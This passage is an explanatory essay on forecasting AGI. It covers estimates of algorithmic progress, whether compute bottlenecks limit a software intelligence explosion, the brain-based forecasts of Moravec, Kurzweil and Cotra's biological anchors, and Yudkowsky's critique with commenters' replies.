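More recent estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. Most tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, but they overlap enough for researchers to link them. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through a third that shares a test with each. On the resulting scale, GPT-5 is about one unit ahead of GPT-4.

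Ho and colleagues used Meta's LLaMA models to separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute. Meta had trained several sizes of each generation with the same methods and data, so comparing them showed how much extra compute improved ability. The equation is C = k log F + b, where C is ability, F is training compute, k is how much ability rises with log F, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k at 0.168 and found that b was rising by 0.297 a year among the leading models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so the compute needed to reach a given ability was falling about sixfold a year.

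On this estimate, better algorithms would have added around 0.3 units a year with no increase in compute. The leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so better algorithms accounted for a little over half of the improvement. But the estimate is very uncertain. The LLaMA 2 models alone imply that required compute fell fourfold a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models imply twentyfold. Ho and colleagues give an overall range of 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no algorithmic progress.

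MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from December 2025, has an even higher figure in its title. Catch-up progress means reaching an ability that somebody else has already reached, with less compute than they used. The post groups models by ability and measures how quickly the compute needed to join each group has fallen. The median is a 16-fold fall per year. Taking other research into account, its author expected about a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

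Catching up is probably easier than going first, because followers know that the result is possible and can often train a small model on a large one's answers, which is called distillation. The small model then looks remarkably efficient because the count leaves out the compute used to train the large one. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation for this sort of reason.

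A commenter on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought the figures were too high for other reasons. Developers may train later models to do well on particular tests, and the questions may leak into their training data. Later models are also more likely to use test-time compute, reasoning at length before they answer. The post's author replied that reasoning was another kind of algorithmic progress, but he accepted that comparing models that think for very different lengths of time might be misleading.

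The studies also disagree about which baseline to measure progress against. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer trains ever larger transformers of the same modern design, the models' advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. The same models therefore show rapid improvement when compared with the LSTM and none when compared with the ordinary transformer. Ho and colleagues avoid choosing a baseline by assuming that better algorithms improve efficiency by the same factor at every scale. They acknowledge that this may be false and say they don't have enough data to test it.

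Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that most of the gain may have come from better data and very little from clever new algorithms. That would make it harder to say how much of the progress came from understanding. Better data can come from working out which textbooks are worth training on, which is a kind of understanding, or from paying a large model to write a billion pages of practice questions, which mostly buys computing power. These studies would count both as algorithmic progress.

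None of the estimates supports an extreme answer. Compute clearly doesn't account for all the progress, since Fritz and Eliza would be hopeless by today's standards on any computer. But most of the benefit hasn't come from ideas that would work equally well on a laptop, either. The sixfold and twentyfold figures are for systems trained on a great deal of hardware, so the same gains may not have been possible without it.

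### Paying computers to do the research

Developers can also use compute to run AI systems that do research. If these systems discover better algorithms, computing power will produce understanding as well as substitute for it. Researchers disagree about how much progress such systems could make without more chips.

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. If research labour and compute are complements, a shortage of one limits what people can do with more of the other, just as a restaurant with one oven can't serve dinner a thousand times faster by hiring a thousand cooks. If they are substitutes, enough clever researchers could make up for having few chips, perhaps by thinking harder about which experiments to run.

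Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might improve itself, set out the dispute in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without new hardware. Researchers at Epoch AI had doubted that it could get far, basing their argument on a formula that economists apply to workers and machines. In Davidson's version, the speed of progress is (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where K is compute and L is research labour, both equal to 1 at today's levels, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other.

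If ρ is negative, unlimited labour can't produce unlimited speed. As L grows, its term shrinks towards zero, and progress approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ) times today's speed. Epoch's researchers took a figure from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which puts the ceiling at about six times. With a ρ of −0.2 the ceiling is 32 times, and with a ρ of zero there is no ceiling.

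Davidson thought that a factory was a poor guide to a research lab. Economists measure what happens when a factory hires more workers, but an AI lab could also get workers who are much smarter or think much faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a lab could run more experiments on the same chips. To the possible objection that only experiments close to full size count, Davidson replied that algorithmic progress hadn't slowed over the previous decade, even though the world had become able to run far fewer such experiments because the largest training runs had grown faster than the supply of chips.

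He thought ρ was most likely between −0.2 and zero, which would allow a large acceleration before compute became a serious obstacle. He gave a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He also said he had thrown the post together quickly.

One reply argued that the formula itself gives wrong answers. In its example, a lab has all of today's compute but only one researcher, Bob, who has average ability and thinks ten times more slowly than everyone else. Bob could use the same formula to conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues would make his work only about four times faster, yet real labs with ordinary employees are already far more than four times faster than he is. Similarly, a lab whose only computer was a man with an abacus could conclude that modern chips would be of little use to it.

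The formula gives these silly answers because it assumes that whatever mix of labour and compute people have is balanced. According to the same reply, the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in thirteen years, and human labour by only three or four. If the two were balanced at the beginning, they can hardly be balanced now. This is a good reason to distrust a ceiling of six, but it doesn't show what the real ceiling is.

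Gundlach and colleagues' results give the sceptics a different argument, which Cunningham and colleagues develop in an appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In the usual model, ability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. A lab that improved its algorithms a thousandfold would have a system a thousand times better on the same chips. As an extreme alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suppose that ability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to a million has no effect. If the lab then doubles its compute, ability rises to 40,000, because the lab can use some of the algorithmic improvement it had already made.

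In that case, even a million brilliant artificial researchers would soon have to wait for someone to build more data centres, because using their discoveries would take more computing power than anyone yet had. The researchers would also need chips to run on, and the lab might prefer to use those chips for training.

Cunningham and colleagues point out, however, that the evidence for this pattern comes from years when compute was growing very quickly. Researchers who expect a bigger computer next year have good reason to look for ideas that work well on bigger computers. If the supply stopped growing, they might look for other ideas and find them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited access to advanced chips, offers some evidence that they would. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites the company's releases as examples of algorithms that came close to the best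 available performance without the largest computers.

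## How did Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra turn brains into dates?

All three forecasters used biology to estimate how much computation AGI would require. They then extended the trend in how much computation people could buy, and looked for the year when it would be enough.

If a brain performs 10^13 operations per second and affordable computers perform 10^10, the computers have to become a thousand times faster, which takes about ten doublings. If their speed doubles every eighteen months, they will match the brain in about fifteen years. In general, the wait is d × log₂(R/A), where R is the required compute, A is the compute available now and d is the doubling time.

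The logarithm makes the method very forgiving of mistakes about the brain. If the brain really performs ten times as many operations as the forecaster thought, the date is only five years later. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec defends himself in this way, saying that even a thousandfold error is just ten years of Moore's law. (He must be assuming that speed doubles every year, since at eighteen months it would be fifteen.)

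A forecaster must also assume how much someone will pay for the computer, and this can matter more than the estimate of the brain's computing power. Ten million dollars buys roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as a thousand dollars. A thousand-dollar computer therefore needs about thirteen doublings to match today's ten-million-dollar one, which would take about twenty years at eighteen months per doubling. In *Mind Children*, Moravec gave a date for brain-like hardware at each of these prices, and the two dates are about twenty years apart.

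### Moravec's retina

Moravec began making such estimates in the early 1970s, when he found that his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for his work on computer vision. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were powerful enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he thought the field lacked computing power and tried to work out how much it needed.

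Moravec first compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits, and estimated that matching the brain would take about 10^12 operations per second. AI researchers were then using computers that managed about 10^6, a millionth of that. But the price of a transistor had fallen a hundredfold every decade, and Intel had begun to put a whole computer on one chip. Moravec proposed connecting a million of these chips, which he thought would take about ten years and a few billion dollars with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. He therefore suggested in a 1978 essay that machines might equal humans "perhaps by the next decade".

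By the end of the 1970s nobody had started such a project. He then estimated that a supercomputer would take about twenty years if people worked as hard on it as the weapons laboratories worked on bombs.

In the mid-1980s Moravec redid the calculation for *Mind Children*, starting from the retina. This thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye picks out edges and movement before signalling the brain. Programmers had written robot-vision software that did much the same job, so he could count how many operations it needed.

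In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) calculates the computing power needed to match the retina. The retina processes about ten images per second, each with about a million points, and a robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. Multiplying these three numbers gives a billion operations per second. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he noted that this was the power of a Cray 2, then one of the world's leading supercomputers.

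For the book, he then scaled his retina estimate up to the whole brain by number of neurons, according to his 2004 note, and arrived at 10^13 operations per second. His 1998 paper puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion. That ratio of 1,000 would give only 10^12, so he must have made some further allowance that he left out of the note.

In 1998 he used volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so his estimate rose to 10^14. Both versions assume that the rest of the brain computes at about the same rate as the retina, per neuron or per cubic centimetre. This is their weak point, because the retina is the part scientists understand best but may not be typical.

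Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a general-purpose computer running at about 3 × 10^12 operations per second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded about as plausible, so the match hardly tests the estimate.

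His figure also assumes very efficient software. It works out to about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind programs that would do the work of a thousand neurons at a time without copying each of them. To write such a program, somebody would have to know what those neurons were doing, or find a way for a computer to learn it.

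To get a date, Moravec extended the trend in how much computing power $1,000 could buy. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every eighteen months in the 1980s, and seemingly every twelve months by the late 1990s. In 1998 an AI program typically had about 5 × 10^8 operations per second to work with. Reaching 10^14 would take between seventeen and eighteen more doublings, or until about 2015 at the fastest of these rates, 2024 at the middle one and 2033 at the slowest. Moravec said that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s.

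He expected supercomputers to have it by about 2008, but he didn't think anyone would use them to run machines with human abilities. Supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars, scientists needed them for physics, and people could already do the same work for much less. He thought such machines would make economic sense only when their computers cost about $1,000.

Moravec had reason to distinguish between the best computers in the world and the ones that AI researchers could use. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but the typical AI program still ran at about a million operations per second. Funding had shrunk and more research groups were sharing it, so they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990 the groups' computing power doubled every year, and programs that could read text, recognise speech and steer cars soon followed. Moravec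 concluded that AI improves at about the same pace as its researchers' hardware.

### Did he predict AI by 2010?

Yudkowsky's dialogue opens with Moravec announcing that "we shall achieve strong AI" in about 2010. Several readers objected that the real Moravec had not said this.

In the comments, Christiano traced the claim to a sentence in *Mind Children* about hardware. Moravec wrote that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Christiano thought the surrounding text put AI's large effects between those years, with a wide margin of error. He later said that Shulman had also found Yudkowsky's account of Moravec uncharitable.

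On page 68 of the book, other commenters found the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. Two pages later, Moravec describes robots that will work beside people in half a century, or about 2038. He expected them to reason far better than humans but to see and move only about as well.

One commenter relied on the 1998 paper, in which the cheap computer is a precondition for serious research, so human-level AI might come some time later. Yudkowsky answered that the paper came ten years after the book, and that Moravec might have revised his argument once his earlier prediction began to look less likely. This is a fair reply to anyone quoting the paper, but it doesn't address page 68 of the book.

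Moravec's 2004 note also counts against the 2010 reading. By the mid-1980s, he says, "even an AI supercomputer seemed unlikely", so he worked out when a $10,000 computer would be powerful enough and got "about 2020 or 2030". He wrote this only six years before 2010, so he had an obvious motive to remember a later date, and he seems to have misremembered the price, which was $1,000 in the sentence Christiano quoted. But the note matches the book on the decade. Yudkowsky's 2010 is therefore probably a misreading, although it resembles what Moravec believed in the 1970s, when he still expected somebody to build a supercomputer for AI.

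The note gives less support to the claim that Moravec was predicting only hardware. He presents it as a history of when he expected "human level robotic intelligence" to arrive, but the only dates he gives are for when computers would be fast enough. Elsewhere he allowed for a delay between the hardware and the intelligence. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots with the mental abilities of a lizard by 2010 and a machine with those of a human by 2040, at least ten years after his date for the hardware.

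"Before 2010" was a cautious forecast of hardware. Moravec's note mentions several supercomputers that had already passed 10^13 operations per second by the early 2000s, although Yudkowsky says supercomputers reached that speed in 2008. Virginia Tech reached it in 2004 for about $6 million by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers. The date for AI matters more to the dispute, because a forecast of 2010 had clearly failed by the time Yudkowsky attacked it, whereas a forecast of 2028 or 2040 had not.

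### Kurzweil and the teenage Yudkowsky

According to Yudkowsky's summary, Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that matching a human brain would take 2 × 10^16 operations per second, and that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed in 2023. His figure was 200 times Moravec's from 1998. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, that difference should have delayed the date by more than eleven years, but Kurzweil's date fell in the same decade as Moravec's.

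He could do so because he expected the doublings to come faster and faster. In the same summary, a $1,000 computer has ten billion times the power of a human brain by 2049, and that much power costs one cent by 2059. Computing power per dollar would have to double about every nine months for the twenty-six years to 2049, then about every seven months for the next ten years. Both rates are a good deal faster than the usual rate for Moore's law.

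Kurzweil's 2023 date was only for hardware, a cheap computer as powerful as a brain. He predicted human-level AI six years later, in 2029, so whether AI matched humans in 2023 is not a test of his forecast.

His chart also continues smoothly for decades after human-level AI arrives. Yudkowsky questioned this at the talk in about 2004, asking whether AIs that could think thousands of times faster than people would improve computers so quickly that the old trend broke down. Kurzweil replied that Moore's law would stay on track because of the AIs' faster research.

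Yudkowsky's own 1999 forecast put the take-off of a self-improving AI in 2020 and predicted a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He gave no probabilities for either date, and later excused this by saying that almost nobody in his circle gave them at the time.

The "Singularity 2005" on his T-shirt was more of a target than a prediction. As he remembers it, he thought people were dying for lack of a superintelligence, so researchers should ignore Moravec's hardware estimate and try to build one sooner. Looking back in 2021, he didn't think hoping for 2005 had been completely foolish, since for all he knew at the time it might have been possible. But he thought the correct answer to when AI would arrive had been "I don't know".

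The dialogue includes his younger self among those whose biological forecasts failed, though he asks readers to "please entirely ignore that part". He didn't want to use his own poor attempt at nineteen as an argument that nobody could do better. His attempt is still relevant, and so is the fact that he was already taking part in online discussions as a minor public intellectual.

### From running a brain to producing one

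Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated the computing power needed to run something like a brain. According to Yudkowsky, someone on the internet estimated in about 2006 how much computation it had taken to produce one, by adding up the computation in every brain that lived before modern humans. The total was about 10^43 operations, though Yudkowsky says he has forgotten the exact figure. Cotra also estimated the computation needed to produce a human-level system, but she used several methods and gave most of the weight to the computation needed to train a neural network.

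Cotra modelled a single company training a single system, although she thought it more likely that many AI projects would transform the economy together, as many inventions did in the industrial revolution. The single training run was easier to calculate. She had reasons to think its result might be too high and others to think it might be too low, and she treated it as a central estimate.

Cotra also started from the speed of the brain. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, had estimated it at between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second, a range that includes both of Moravec's retina-based estimates and Kurzweil's. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal about once a second. If each signal counts as one FLOP, the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, which is in the middle of Carlsmith's range.

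Cotra raised this to 10^16 for a machine because she assumed that engineers would use computation less efficiently than nature does. She based the adjustment partly on comparisons between evolved and artificial systems. For instance, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft used about as much computation as a honeybee, and she thought it was about as impressive. Alexander, who summarised her report for Astral Codex Ten in 2022, said he had no idea what the comparison meant.

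If each parameter accounts for about ten FLOP per second, a network running at 10^16 FLOP per second would have about 10^15 parameters, compared with about 10^11 in GPT-3. Larger networks need more training examples, and past machine-learning projects suggested that training a network with 10^15 parameters would take about 10^30 FLOP, multiplied by a factor that depends on its "horizon".

The horizon is how long a system has to wait to find out whether it has done well. A slot machine player finds out in a second, while someone starting a company may need ten years. An AI that can learn to write books by practising sentences gets quick feedback from short examples, but one that has to finish a whole book before anyone can judge it needs far more computation for each example.

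Cotra didn't know which was closer to the truth, so she used short, medium and long horizons, each requiring a thousand times more compute than the one before. Alexander describes them as a few minutes, a few hours and a few years, though these labels are loose, since a thousand times three minutes is about two days. Even with the short horizon, training would have taken Japan's 10^17-FLOP-per-second supercomputer about 300,000 years.

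Her other anchors either don't use neural network scaling or apply it to something else. The lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run. Multiplying 10^15 FLOP per second by the roughly 10^9 seconds a person takes to grow up gives 10^24 FLOP, only about ten times what GPT-3 took. Alexander observed that if that were enough, OpenAI should have stumbled on human-level AI while developing GPT-4. He thought the obvious explanation was that evolution has already shaped children's brains, so they don't start from nothing.

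The evolution anchor is meant to include that earlier work. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds, with perhaps 10^20 of them alive at any moment. Each performs about 10^5 FLOP per second, so the total is about 10^41 FLOP. The calculation treats every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, because nematodes are so numerous that other animals hardly affect the total.

Alexander's 2026 article in Astral Codex Ten gives this anchor as 10^45, ten thousand times higher. He doesn't explain the change, and the inputs he listed in 2022 multiply to 10^41, so the lower figure is better supported. The discrepancy matters less than its size suggests, because nobody could come close to affording either amount for many decades.

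Evolution produced the brain by searching for a compact set of genes that could grow one, and Cotra based her genome anchor on the idea that AI researchers might be able to do something similar. She counted about 7.5 × 10^8 parameters in the human genome, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3 has. But a genome has to grow into a brain before anyone can tell how good it is, so she gave the anchor a long horizon, which brought the estimate to 10^33 FLOP. Alexander objected that much of the genome has nothing to do with intelligence, and that one Japanese plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours.

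Cotra then weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them. The table gives Astral Codex Ten's rounded figures for the compute and the weights. The costs are based on a 2020 price of about $1 per 10^17 FLOP.

| Anchor | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at 2020 prices | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^24 | $10 million | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^30 | $10 trillion | 20% |
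| Neural network, medium horizon | 10^33 | $10 quadrillion | 30% |
| Genome | 10^33 | $10 quadrillion | 10% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^36 | $10 quintillion | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | $10^24 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%, and Alexander doesn't explain the other 10%. Nearly two-thirds of the total is on neural networks. So although people call the method "biological anchors", it uses biology mainly to set the size of the network, and most of the forecast depends on how the computing power needed to train a network grows with its size.

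### Three trends and a crossing

Moravec and Kurzweil used one trend, the growth in computing power that a given sum of money would buy. Cotra added two more because she expected companies to spend more and researchers to find better algorithms as chips became cheaper.

Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. It had recently been halving only every three or four years, but she had heard promising things about new chips and expected the faster long-term trend to return.

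To forecast spending, Cotra started from the most expensive training run up to then, for DeepMind's StarCraft program, which cost a little over $1 million. If the trend continued, the most expensive run would cost $1 billion by 2025. After that, she assumed spending would double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of GDP. The Manhattan Project took about 0.5% of American GDP at its height.

Cotra had the least confidence in her figure for algorithms. Hernandez and Brown's results implied that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every sixteen months. On fixed hardware, the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems had halved every thirteen months for two decades. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with a halving every two to three years, because researchers had no transformative system on which to test their ideas directly, as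 they could with image classifiers. Such a system might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other, and that some readers might reasonably want to adjust the measured rates in the opposite direction.

In a rough version of the calculation, a training run of 10^33 FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars in 2020. If both the price of compute and the amount required halve every two and a half years, each halves eight times by 2040. Together, these declines cut the cost by a factor of about 65,000, to roughly $150 billion. If spending starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, it reaches about $180 billion in 2040, so a company could barely afford the training run.

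Cotra's full forecast was later than this. She put the probability that transformative AI would exist at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and just under 80% by 2100. Her median is later partly because her model spreads each anchor over a wide range of possible values and puts a quarter of the weight on the two anchors that require the most computation, though the figures in the rough version are also heavily rounded. By 2022 she had moved her own median to an earlier date, about 2040.

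Because three trends combine, an error in an anchor moves the date even less in this model than in Moravec's. On these assumptions, the effective compute that a company can afford grows tenfold about every two and a half years, so a tenfold error in an anchor moves its date by only that much. Once spending reaches its limit, growth depends on better chips and algorithms, and each further factor of ten takes about four years.

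Alexander tried his own assumptions. He changed the weights, cut the limit on spending to 0.1% of GDP, slowed economic growth from 3% to 2%, and had the price of compute halve every three and a half years. He also sped up algorithmic progress, so that the compute needed halved every year and a half. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Four of the six anchors still gave dates between 2030 and 2070, while under the long-horizon network and evolution anchors, AI would probably not arrive this century.

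This makes the forecast look more robust than it was. Most of Alexander's changes moved the predicted date later, but faster algorithms moved it earlier, so they partly cancelled out. The anchors partly cancel out too. In 2026 he reported that using only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changed the result. An error in one of the trends affects the forecast more, because it grows with every year the forecast covers.

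## Why did Yudkowsky say such forecasts never work, and what did critics answer?

Yudkowsky had been arguing about AGI dates derived from brains for more than twenty years when Cotra posted her report, and he thought it repeated the old mistake. The full title of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* calls the method "The Trick That Never Works". Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue for both sides, so his opponents sometimes concede points that the real people might have contested. He partly admits this when the OpenPhil character has to explain how its model fits the history of computing. He prints only a note that he can't predict the answer, and his own character then says he isn't convinced.

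Karnofsky and readers in the comments gave the substantive answers. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described the comments as "pretty negative", even though Yudkowsky had founded LessWrong, where they appeared, and many of its readers admired him.

### Three factors and one graph

Yudkowsky argues that people often foresee an invention but almost never its date. Some people expected nuclear weapons and aeroplanes but did not predict that they would arrive in 1945 and 1903, and two years before each arrived, others still said it was fifty years away. He is willing to predict that AGI will arrive eventually, because brains show that general intelligence is possible and researchers keep working on it. Predicting the date requires more facts, and not knowing one of them can ruin the forecast.

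Yudkowsky says three factors determine when AGI arrives: how much compute people have, how much they understand, and how much compute AGI requires at each level of understanding. Available compute rises over time and required compute falls as people learn more, so available compute should eventually reach the required amount. But forecasters have a graph only of available compute. Yudkowsky compares them to someone who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there.

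Invented figures show how much the missing graphs matter. Suppose a company can afford a training run of 10^24 FLOP today, and ten times more every four years. If AGI now requires 10^30 FLOP and better methods cut that tenfold every twelve years, the company can afford to train AGI in 18 years. If better methods cut it tenfold every two years, the company can do so in eight. If AGI now requires 10^36 FLOP, the slower rate gives 36 years and the faster one 16. The chart of computing power is identical in all four cases. A range of eight to 36 years would be useful to someone with no idea when AGI will arrive, but Yudkowsky denies that anyone knows enough to give even this range.

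Shulman gave compute "pride of place" partly because he thought it produces some of the missing understanding. More compute lets researchers run more experiments and try methods that nobody would bother with on a small machine. If that is right, the hardware chart also gives some evidence about the growth of understanding, which Yudkowsky thinks nobody can chart. Shulman granted that if compute and research labour had always grown in step, nobody could tell from history which mattered more. He therefore relied on cases where one had grown without the other, such as old programs run on new computers, and on data about how well each predicts the results of individual papers.

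Kosoy objected to this reasoning because the amount of labour affects how fast algorithms improve, so even a constant workforce keeps making them better. The slow growth of the research workforce therefore doesn't show that algorithms changed little. Charlie Steiner added that even if hardware is very informative in general, better software might still change the compute required for AGI by more than twenty orders of magnitude.

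Another commenter, Adam Shimi, thought Yudkowsky could accept that compute was the best evidence available, because even the best evidence may be poor. Shulman gives good reasons to track compute before anything else, but his evidence is about what drove past progress and doesn't establish how much compute AGI requires.

### Twenty watts

The forecasters took that figure from biology. Yudkowsky parodies this by predicting that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, about the power a human brain runs on. Anyone who knows that neurons use energy to pump ions across their membranes, while chips use it to switch currents, can see that the comparison is useless. He thinks brains and AIs use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computing power seems more sensible only because we don't know how either of them uses it.

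Alexander offers a similar parody. A Victorian scientist wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. He notices that the Moon travels through space and wrongly estimates that it is 220 miles across. Ships have been doubling in length about every eighteen years, and the longest is about 200 metres, so they need almost eleven more doublings to match the Moon. Counting from 1858, that gives 2052, the same as Cotra's median. Alexander admits that he adjusted the numbers to get this date.

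These parodies are effective against the view that matching the brain's resources is enough to produce AGI. The watts method would have predicted that AGI would arrive decades ago, and supercomputers did not become intelligent when they passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed.

But compute is much more closely connected with intelligence than power consumption is. Karnofsky said he would be interested in a forecast based on power if the facts about power were like the facts about compute. AI would have to improve systematically as it used more power. It would also have to have shown roughly insect-like abilities when it used roughly as much power as an insect, and to have started managing tasks such as vision and speech as its consumption came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. Power meets these conditions only in so far as using more of it allows more computation.

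Unlike the length of a ship, compute can also replace insight. People with no idea how to build a mind could in principle rerun something like evolution, so the amount of compute evolution used is some evidence of the most that AGI could require, even if nobody would ever build it that way. Yudkowsky says that researchers inventing programs use computation too differently from evolution for the comparison to mean anything. One commenter answered that AI research isn't independent of evolution, since some researchers study the brain and copy what they find.

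None of this shows that engineers will use computation about as efficiently as the brain does. Karnofsky thought there was some reason to expect them to come close, and more reason than there was to expect them to match its use of power, but he was relying on judgement. The watts argument shows that the brain's speed alone can't fix a date for AGI, but not that it is irrelevant.

Commenters also argued over Yudkowsky's claim that the brain's wasteful use of energy suggests wasteful software. One argued that the usual physical minimum for energy use applies only to a computation that takes forever or gets half its answers wrong. Another replied that this missed the point, because a brain could use energy very efficiently and still take far more steps than necessary. That is true, but for the same reason, the brain's energy use is weak evidence about its software.

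### Can several doubtful estimates make a good one?

Cotra used six anchors because she wasn't sure of any of them, but Yudkowsky didn't think this helped. He imagined someone using Moore's Law of Mad Science to predict when the world will end, with five ways of estimating the IQ of the cleverest people and three ways of estimating the IQ needed to destroy lesser systems. He thought that combining the answers would still produce nonsense, even with wide margins of error, and worried that the alternative calculations would make readers trust the result more.

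*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply to Alexander, explains when this sort of estimating works. If someone multiplies five guesses that are each wrong by about a factor of two, some will be too high and others too low, so the final answer will typically be wrong by a factor of less than five. The post's own estimate of the number of car dealerships in the United States, made this way, is wrong by a factor of about ten. The method depends on every guess being roughly right. If one of them could be wrong by a factor of a billion, being careful with the other four doesn't help.

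The post also gives little weight to Alexander's observation that Cotra's highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. It uses the example of an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth, with a 10% chance that the return of Christ ends all work and a 10% chance that aliens share their technology. A prime minister who was told that these extremes cancel out would still wonder whether to trust the rest of the forecast.

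The comparison is unfair to the evolution anchor, as the author partly admits by calling it ridiculous. Karnofsky thought it was reasonable to reject evolution's total as a median, but not to dismiss it as irrelevant, since people can presumably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. The anchor makes sense as a ceiling, and Cotra gave it a weight of only 10%. Still, using several anchors only protects a forecaster against choosing the wrong one, and doesn't help if the right answer is unrelated to all of them.

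### When the method changes

Yudkowsky expected the people who build AGI to use a method that the forecast didn't include. He points out that builders only recently learned to make good use of large amounts of compute. In 2006, Netflix offered a million dollars for a better way to predict how its customers would rate films. The best entry in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 separate models. According to Yudkowsky, there was no standard way to get a better answer by training one much larger model instead, since wider neural networks hardly helped and deeper ones didn't work.

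A forecaster in 2007 who carefully estimated how much computing power AGI would need with the methods of the day would therefore have estimated the wrong thing. Yudkowsky thinks Cotra may have made the same mistake by estimating parameters and training examples, since the first AGI might not be purely a neural network. He also expects researchers to look for methods that need less computing power, and if the known method would take until 2050, they have thirty years to find another.

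Cotra's model assumed that better algorithms halved the required compute every two to three years. Yudkowsky tested this assumption on past systems. It implied that GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019, should have been possible with methods from before 2017 and only about twice the compute. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016, came about ten years after 2006, enough time for three or four halvings. A program built with 2006 methods should therefore have been able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. He thought this was plainly wrong, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to find ways to train networks with several layers.

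Cotra answered him in the comments under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where she explained what she meant by the "compute requirements" of a given year. She imagines a team about as large as AlphaGo's, with as much money and compute as it wants and two to five years to solve the problem. The requirement is the compute in the cheapest plan the team can come up with. The team can invent better methods during that time, so one that started in 2006 would have had until as late as 2011 to do so.

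Yudkowsky's test holds the methods fixed, so it doesn't quite test Cotra's model. She did think good researchers could have matched AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more compute, and GPT-2 a couple of years earlier with somewhat more. She wasn't sure of the exact ratios, and called her definition convoluted but the best she had found after about ten hours of thought.

Her definition answers the objection, but it makes the requirement include a guess about how fast people learn, because nobody can observe what an imaginary team would have invented with unlimited money. Yudkowsky had said that the speed of learning was one of the things nobody could graph.

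Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs with transformers supports Yudkowsky on the narrower point. Even in networks far smaller than GPT-2, LSTMs needed up to 29 times as much compute as transformers. Cotra's figure of "about twice" was therefore much too low for anyone who had to keep using LSTMs. But a well-funded team in 2017 might have discovered the transformer, and then her figure could be right.

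Kokotajlo suggested that an average rate of progress could combine two kinds of progress. Ordinary improvements might halve the required compute more slowly than Cotra assumed, while a major idea about once a decade reduced it much faster. The average might then be reasonable over thirty years but badly wrong for any particular two years. A forecast of when AGI arrives would therefore depend heavily on when the next major idea came.

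Karnofsky doubted that a new paradigm was as likely as Yudkowsky thought. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had been the main source of breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and neural networks had been a serious contender for most of AI's history. He argued that paradigms may have changed more often before 2012 because the field was making less progress. He considered a dramatic change possible but wouldn't confidently expect one by 2040.

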